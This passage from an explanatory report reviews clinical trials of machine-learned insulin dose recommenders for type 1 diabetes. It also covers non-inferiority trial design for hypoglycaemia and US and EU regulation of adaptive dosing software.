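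The learning may even have done harm. The software could change CR by no more than 15% at a time, but repeated changes raised it by a median of 45% over the 13 weeks. For someone who started at 10 grams per unit, a rise of that size would cut the dose for a 60-gram meal from 6 units to 4.1. Average time in range fell from 75% in the first week of adjustment to 66% in the last. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement partly to an algorithm that gave too much weight to avoiding hypoglycaemia.

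### The human studies together

The table includes all the studies above that tested learned settings or doses at home and reported glucose results. Each comparison lists the learned result first, and a dash means the published summaries give no result.

| System | Participants | Design | Time in range | Hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D, pilot | 10 on injections | 6 weeks, no control group | No significant change | Weekly lows after meals fell from 4.5 to 2.0 (p = 0.1) |
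| ABC4D, trial | 37 on injections | Crossover with standard calculator, 12 weeks each | Daytime change +0.1 v +1.9 points (p = 0.53) | – |
| PEPPER | 54 on pumps or injections | Crossover with standard calculator, 12 weeks each | 62.5% v 58.4% (p = 0.27) | Below 70: 2.2% v 2.3% |
| McGill | 84 on injections | Parallel groups, standard calculator, 12 weeks | No difference, but A1c 0.40 points lower | No difference, no severe lows |
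| Virginia | 80 on injections | Parallel groups, 3 months | No significant difference | – |
| Oregon, nearest neighbours | 16 people | 4-week feasibility study | Fell overnight | Fell overnight, not by day |
| Oregon, DailyDose | 25 on injections | 8 weeks, no control group | No significant change | No significant change |
| DreaMed | 122 on pumps | Parallel groups, physicians' adjustments, 6 months | Not inferior | – |
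| Weekly adaptation with automated delivery | 35 on pumps | Crossover with ordinary pump, 13 weeks each | 69% v 66% (p = 0.22) | Below 70: 1.6% v 3.0% (p = 0.002) |

Only the ABC4D, PEPPER and McGill trials compared a learned recommender with a standard calculator for several weeks at home. Together they enrolled fewer than 200 people. The McGill software changed basal as well as mealtime insulin. None of the studies in the table found a significant increase in hypoglycaemia, but small trials could miss one.

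### Indirect evidence from type 2 diabetes

In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Glucose usually changes more slowly and severe lows are less common, so dosing errors tend to be less dangerous. A recommender's success in type 2 is therefore only weak evidence about how well it would choose mealtime doses in type 1.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a system that learns from a model of how patients respond and then recommends insulin doses in hospital. In a trial with 16 inpatients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. However, the trial had no control group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway, with regular meals and staff who give insulin on time.

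The October 2026 review covers stronger evidence from Chinese hospitals, where researchers compared machine-learned dose advice with senior endocrinologists for five days. Average time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, a difference that could be due to chance, and hypoglycaemia did not increase. Physicians adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. This contrasts sharply with ABC4D, but a doctor accepting a dose for a patient is in a different position from someone who must deal with the result alone that evening.

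In another trial in the review, people at home told a voice assistant their morning glucose level and received a new basal dose. After eight weeks, glucose control was good in 81% of the assistant's users and 25% of those under standard care. The assistant used fixed, clinician-approved rules rather than learning how to dose, but it adjusted each person's dose 7.3 times on average, versus 1.6 in standard care. Frequent adjustment by a simple rule can therefore help a great deal when a person's starting dose is wrong.

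### Where the reviews go beyond the data

Unsworth, Avari and colleagues, in *Adaptive bolus calculators for people with type 1 diabetes*, found six studies published by October 2022. All were small feasibility studies or had too few participants to give a reliable answer. Nobody was blinded, so knowing which system was in use could have influenced how participants behaved and how staff assessed them. Overall, the studies showed no significant improvement. Two found less time below range after meals or a smaller rise in glucose, but both were short and took place in controlled settings.

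The review's conclusion is a little more hopeful than this evidence. It describes results from small trials or simulations as promising and calls for more studies "to support personalized and adaptive management". Those studies might equally show that adaptation adds little. Some of the reviewers had worked on ABC4D and PEPPER, so they knew the systems well but also had an interest in their future.

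The October 2026 review makes stronger claims about safety, concluding that AI-assisted dosing "consistently" had a favourable safety profile, with no increase in severe hypoglycaemia. One of its seven trials followed six adults for a week on each treatment, and another consisted of two 20-hour sessions in a hotel. Severe lows would be unlikely in such trials even if a system doubled their frequency. PEPPER excluded anyone who had needed help with a low in the previous six months, which made severe episodes even rarer.

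Most of the trials provide no evidence about learned meal doses, because only ABC4D and PEPPER involved an adaptive bolus calculator. Three others tested automated insulin delivery, and the remaining two were in people with type 2 diabetes. One of the automated delivery trials used a neural network trained to imitate an existing dosing algorithm, so the researchers intended it to achieve similar glucose control. The review also omits the DreaMed and McGill trials, which both appear to fit its criteria. Including them would have made the evidence for software that updates settings more favourable and shown more clearly who might benefit.

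The reviewers suggest that systems do better when they deliver insulin automatically than when patients must accept each recommendation. But the automated systems differ from ABC4D and PEPPER in almost every other respect, including how often they adjust insulin, so the comparison can't show that automatic delivery is the reason.

### Why did most of the trials find no benefit?

Researchers often point out that participants already had good control, and Avari and colleagues suggest this may explain PEPPER's result. The figures only partly support that explanation. With the standard calculator, participants still spent 38.6% of the time above 180 mg/dL, or more than nine hours a day, so there was plenty of room for improvement, though perhaps not through meal doses alone. ABC4D and PEPPER both assume that basal insulin is correct. If it isn't, larger meal doses can compensate only partly,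 and they increase the risk of low blood glucose after eating.

The McGill trial fits the idea that people with poorer control gain more, since its participants started with an average A1c of 8.6%. But its software also adjusted basal insulin, so either the high starting A1c or the basal adjustment could explain the benefit. UC San Diego lists a new DailyDose trial for people on injections with an A1c or equivalent sensor estimate of 7.5% to 11.5%. It may help to show whether people with poorer control at the start benefit more.

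A related and probably better explanation is the quality of the calculator's settings. PEPPER's staff reviewed basal dose, CR and CF at enrolment, which improved the starting point for both treatments. In Montreal, both groups began with their existing settings, so the learned system had more errors to correct. The same pattern appeared in the simulations, where ESCADA improved much more on an untuned calculator than on a tuned one.

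A recommender also can't help if it hardly changes anything. PEPPER could learn from fewer than half its cases, and 12 weeks gave it few examples of any unusual situation. Total bolus insulin was almost the same with PEPPER and the calculator (32.6 and 32.8 units a day), but individual doses may still have changed. In Montreal, total insulin was also similar in both groups, even though many people's settings had changed a lot. The change in each person's CR would be a better measure than total insulin. Large changes don't guarantee a benefit either, as the 45% rise in CR in the automated pump trial shows.

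The ABC4D researchers emphasise rejected advice when explaining their result. The number of rejected doses alone would not account for it. If ABC4D could raise time in range by five percentage points when people always followed it, accepting 79% of its doses should still raise it by about four, provided the rejected doses were typical. But they may not have been typical, because people are most likely to reject a dose that differs from what they expect. Those are also the doses through which a learned recommender could improve on the old settings, so by rejecting them, participants may have turned ABC4D back into something close to their usual calculator.

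Rejected recommendations can also disrupt the learning. Suppose the software recommends 6 units, the person takes 5, and glucose ends too high. If the software doesn't account for the change, it will attribute the high glucose to a 6-unit dose and recommend more next time, which the person may trust even less. PEPPER avoided this by recording the dose actually taken.

How a system presents its changes may affect whether people accept them. Participants in the ABC4D pilot and PEPPER trial could not see their current learned settings, so they might notice only that a familiar meal now came with an unfamiliar dose. The McGill app showed the old and new settings side by side each week and asked users to acknowledge them. Its low override rate fits this explanation, but isn't directly comparable with ABC4D's acceptance rate because it is based on weekly settings and ABC4D's is based on individual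 meal doses.

People can have good reasons to reject a recommended dose. Someone who plans to cycle home after lunch, for example, has information that the software may lack. Some of ABC4D's doses may also have been rejected because they were too large, and if so, following them would have led to more lows. PEPPER had a higher acceptance rate and still did not produce a significant benefit.

The remaining possibility is that learned meal doses have little advantage over a calculator with recently reviewed settings. Once the carbohydrate ratio is about right, much of the remaining variation is unpredictable noise, and adjusting for it can make a good setting worse. The ABC4D result fits this explanation well. The PEPPER result does not rule out a useful gain, but the trial was too small to establish one and included too many other features to attribute any gain to learning. The McGill result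 suggests that regular adjustment can help people whose A1c is high and whose settings nobody has reviewed recently, although the software might have achieved the same improvement by changing only their basal insulin.

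## What would show that a learned recommender adds no hypoglycaemia?

Trials of learned recommenders have so far been small, and a small trial can easily find no significant increase in hypoglycaemia even if the software causes one. Suppose 20 people use a learned recommender and another 20 use a calculator. Time below 70 mg/dL averages 3% with the recommender and 2% with the calculator, with a standard deviation between people of 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.9 to +2.9 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes an extra 40 minutes of low glucose a day.

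### Non-inferiority trials

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two treatments are equal, and a trial with too few people tends not to reject that assumption. A non-inferiority trial instead assumes that the recommender is worse by at least a margin, which the researchers choose in advance as the largest increase in hypoglycaemia they would accept. They conclude that the recommender is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. The example above fails with a margin of 1 point because its interval extends to 2.9.

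*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) used this kind of test for a pump system that sets every dose automatically. For 13 weeks, 219 people used the system and 107 continued their usual treatment with a CGM. The margin allowed up to 1 percentage point more time below 54 mg/dL. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.04, well within the margin. But the margin was generous. People on usual treatment spent a median of 0.2% of their time below 54 mg/dL, or about three minutes a day. Another point would have added 14 minutes a day and taken them past the recommended maximum of 1%.

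Hypoglycaemia needs its own margin, because a margin for time in range does not protect against lows. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* set its margin at 5 percentage points of time in range, based on an international consensus on what patients would notice clinically. A system could still pass if time below range doubled from 2% to 4% and time in range fell by the same 2 points.

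### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = 2(zα + zβ)²σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of time below range between people and δ is the margin. The value of zα limits the chance of passing a recommender whose true increase equals the margin (1.96 for a one-sided 2.5%). The value of zβ sets the chance of passing a recommender that truly makes no difference (0.84 for 80%). If σ is 3 points and the margin is 1 point, n is 2 × 2.8² × 9, or about 141 people per arm.

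Published trials give a rough idea of the real σ. Russell and colleagues report that the middle half of people on usual treatment spent between 0.8% and 3.1% of their time below 70 mg/dL, which would make σ about 1.7 percentage points if the values followed a bell curve. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, the middle half ranged from 0.8% to 5.4% with an ordinary pump and sensor, which would make σ about 3.4 points under the same assumption.

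| Source of σ | σ | People per arm, margin of 1 point | People per arm, margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment with a CGM | 1.7 points | 45 | 181 |
| Illustration above | 3.0 points | 141 | 565 |
| Ordinary pump and sensor | 3.4 points | 181 | 726 |

The true σ is probably higher than these estimates, because they are based on the middle half of participants and leave out the few people who have far more lows than the rest. A higher σ would increase the number of participants needed, while adjusting for each person's time below range before the trial would reduce it. If a fifth of participants drop out, 141 per arm becomes 176. The formula also assumes that the recommender has no effect on lows. If it adds 0.3 points, only 0.7 points of the margin remain, and the trial needs about 288 people per arm.

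Halving the non-inferiority margin quadruples the number of participants a trial needs, so researchers have a reason to choose a wide margin. For someone who spends 1.8% of the time below range, a margin of 1 percentage point would allow that time to increase by more than half. A margin of 0.5 percentage points, about seven minutes a day, would be easier to defend to patients.

A crossover trial needs far fewer people than a parallel-group trial, but it is less suitable when an algorithm learns each person's dose settings. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* puts the gain in statistical power at about fourfold. The McGill researchers still chose parallel groups because they thought it unethical to reverse large dose changes halfway through, and because participants might have carried what they had learned into the calculator period.

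A recommender that never changed a dose would pass a non-inferiority test, and a harmful one might pass if its users ignored most of its advice. The researchers should therefore repeat the analysis among people who followed the advice, and the trial should also have to show a benefit. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes a sensible design in which participants who started with an A1c above 8% had to show a larger fall in A1c, with non-inferiority for time below 70 mg/dL as a secondary goal. For those who started at 8% or less, the main goal was to reduce time below 70 mg/dL.

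### Severe episodes are too rare for small trials

A trial of ABC4D's size, with 33 people followed for 12 weeks on the recommender, provides 7.6 person-years of observation. Even if nobody had a severe low, the upper 95% bound on the rate would be

−ln(0.05) / 7.6 ≈ 3 / 7.6 ≈ 0.4 per person-year

or 40 per 100 person-years. Russell and colleagues cite a rate of 24.1 in an American registry that counted only episodes with unconsciousness or seizure. At that rate, a trial of this size would still have about a one in six chance of recording none. The 42 people who used the McGill algorithm had no severe lows in about 9.7 person-years, which leaves an upper bound of 31 per 100.

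The bionic pancreas trial was several times larger but still did not settle the question. There were 10 severe hypoglycaemic episodes with the automated system and 3 with usual treatment, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years (p = 0.39). A rough calculation from these counts gives a confidence interval for the rate ratio of about 0.5 to 6, so the system could have halved the rate of severe episodes or raised it sixfold.

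A trial would need about 220 person-years in each arm, or about 950 people for 12 weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in severe hypoglycaemia from 10.8 to 21.6 episodes per 100 person-years. The actual number needed would be higher because the same person often has several episodes. Time below 54 mg/dL is a more practical measure for a trial, although it does not identify who needed help. Only follow-up of many users after release is likely to give a useful estimate of the severe rate.

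### Four stages before general use

Developers can start by testing the recommender in simulation, on virtual patients who have the problems that earlier simulations mostly left out, such as unsafe seed doses, unrecorded snacks and insulin needs that drop by a fifth in a week. They should include small children among the virtual patients, fix the pass mark in advance, and retune the comparison calculator's settings from the same meal records. A recommender that causes lows at this stage should go no further. Passing shows only that the recommender copes with the problems its developers thought of.

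In a silent comparison, the software receives real patients' data and calculates doses that nobody takes, while patients and clinicians choose doses as usual. This can expose missing readings, clock errors and doses that are far too high or too low. Reviewers can investigate every large disagreement, such as when the software recommends 7 units and a clinician chose 5.

Silent running can also be used to compare two programs. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which a neural network and the pump algorithm it imitates ran on identical inputs, and their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. This shows that the network copies the algorithm closely, but not that either program's doses were right. Silent running can't show what would have happened if an untaken dose had been given,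 and it doesn't test exploration.

**Supervised use with capped changes.** People now take the recommended doses, but clinicians check the larger changes. The McGill team's 30% threshold for approval applied to the total change since the start or the last approval. Limiting the total matters because weekly steps of 10% could triple a carbohydrate ratio in 12 weeks. The clinicians approved every change they reviewed, but the trial can't show whether this was because the algorithm was sensible or because the reviewers were too trusting.

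The researchers should also count how often the safety limits take effect. In the PEPPER trial, the limits constrained a median of 5% of recommended doses. A sudden rise in that share for one person would suggest that the model no longer fits that person. This stage can reveal obvious failures and show whether people accept the advice, but it can't show how safe the software would be without supervision.

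The last stage should be a randomised trial comparing the recommender with a calculator whose carbohydrate ratio and correction factor someone also retunes, on the same schedule and from the same data. In the McGill trial, people in the control group or their physicians made 65 changes over the 12 weeks, so the trial compared weekly learned updates with ordinary care. Both groups should have access to any basal adjustment so that the trial can isolate the effect of learned meal doses. A third group with unchanged settings would show how much of the benefit comes from retuning alone.

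Both groups should also have the same amount of staff contact and the same rules for reporting problems. In the bionic pancreas trial, researchers recorded 214 episodes of high glucose as adverse events in the automated group and 2 in the other. Nearly all the 214 came from failed infusion sets, which staff had to report only for the automated group. That group also had 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 in the other. Similar differences in a trial of meal doses could lead researchers to undercount or overcount hypoglycaemia. The trial should last at least six months, since 12 weeks gives little time for a person's needs to change.

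### Stopping rules and subgroups

The McGill protocol let investigators withdraw someone for not following the protocol, for pregnancy, or if they judged that continuing was against the person's interest. A trial of a bandit needs more specific rules, because the algorithm may keep recommending a dose that it wrongly classes as safe. One reasonable rule would return a person to their last approved settings after any severe low, or after two weeks in which their glucose was below 54 mg/dL more than 1% of the time.

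An independent board should also be able to pause the whole trial, but counting severe lows is not a reliable way to detect harm. Suppose 50 people use the recommender for 12 weeks, and the board will pause the trial at the fourth severe low. If the true rate is 10.8 severe lows per 100 person-years, there is about a 4% chance of pausing the trial needlessly. If the recommender triples that rate, the chance of a pause is still only about 50%. The board therefore needs to watch time below 54 mg/dL as well.

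An average can hide harm if lows become rarer in some people and more common in others. The groups that matter most are young children, people with impaired awareness or a previous severe low, and people already near their A1c goal. Trials tend to leave out those at highest risk. The McGill trial, for example, excluded pregnant women and anyone who had had a severe low in the previous month.

People with impaired awareness need their own trial, or a much larger share of the places in a general one. If they make up 17.5% of participants, as in the Edinburgh clinic, a trial with 141 people per arm will include about 25 of them in each arm. With a σ of 3 points, the confidence interval for that subgroup would extend 1.7 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimated difference of zero would not meet a 1-point margin.

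### US rules for dosing software

In June 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Advisor Pro, DreaMed's clinician-approved product, and in doing so created a category for software that recommends changes to insulin treatment. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) puts such software in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Later makers can bring a product to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold.

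The order requires makers to specify how much data the software needs, provide "robust data" on the clinical validity of its recommendations, show that users understand them, and reduce the risk from dosing errors to a clinically acceptable level. It sets no numerical limit on hypoglycaemia and does not require a randomised trial. It also excludes software intended for automated dosing. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) established a separate class II category for programs that control a pump directly.

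A bandit that advises people on meal doses would probably fall under the 2018 rule, because FDA already regulates sensor-informed dose calculators under it. FDA's public database, *Total Product Life Cycle*, lists clearances for Dexcom, Insulet and Welldoc in that group. It also lists a 2022 report of two hypoglycaemic events linked to a program fault and an inadequate user interface, and two class II recalls by Insulet in 2025. Class II covers products that may cause temporary harm or have a remote chance of causing serious harm. These counts can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs, because the database doesn't give the number of users and many events go unreported.

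### The evidence behind Advisor Pro

Advisor Pro analyses pump, meal and sensor data and recommends changes to basal rates, CR and CF. Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes two small clinical studies. In the first, nine specialists in Germany, Israel and Slovenia each recommended settings for the same 15 young pump users. The software's recommended basal rates and CRs were generally similar to theirs, but its CFs differed. The specialists also disagreed with one another.

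The second study followed 13 children for six weeks, 6 treated on the software's advice and 7 by a physician. Time in range rose and time below 70 mg/dL fell in the software group compared with the physician group. The FDA judged the two studies "not sufficient to demonstrate increased effectiveness" on the usual clinical outcomes. It authorised the product because more frequent adjustment would probably help patients, and because a professional had to review every recommendation before the patient saw it. The original authorisation covered pump users over 6 and under 65, and excluded people on injections, pregnant women and users of automated insulin delivery.

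The evidence improved after authorisation. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that the later six-month trial found the software non-inferior to physicians on hypoglycaemia too. That review gives the number of participants as 108, whereas *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1* gives 122. The McGill researchers wrote in September 2025 that people on injections had no commercially available system that readjusts doses using sensor data.

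### Algorithms that change after approval

A learned recommender can change in two ways. It may work as intended and move one person's CR from 10 to 12 under an updating rule that the regulator has already reviewed. Or the maker may change the rule itself, for example by allowing larger steps or retraining the model on new patients. Changing the rule could make every user's doses less safe at once.

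For such changes, US makers can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test and release them, and their risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes covered by an authorised plan need no new marketing application, while some others still do. As of December 2026, the current version of the policy is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which is guidance and not legally binding. For a bandit, a useful plan would set the hypoglycaemia margin that each new version must meet and specify the data used to test it.

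### European rules

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb, as the Hedia calculator is, if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of software in all three classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices.

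The EU's AI Act will add duties for makers. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI medical devices count as high-risk unless they are in the narrow group that makers can certify themselves, so a learned recommender would almost certainly be high-risk. Industry groups lobbied for the AI requirements to apply only through the device rules, but legislators rejected that in a deal of 7 May 2026, so makers will have to comply with both laws.

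The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. A European Parliament summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. A dosing app on an ordinary phone would have until the later date because it is a medical device. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the earlier date concerns uses such as employment and education.

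The AI Act has a counterpart to the American change plan. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the maker specified in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.
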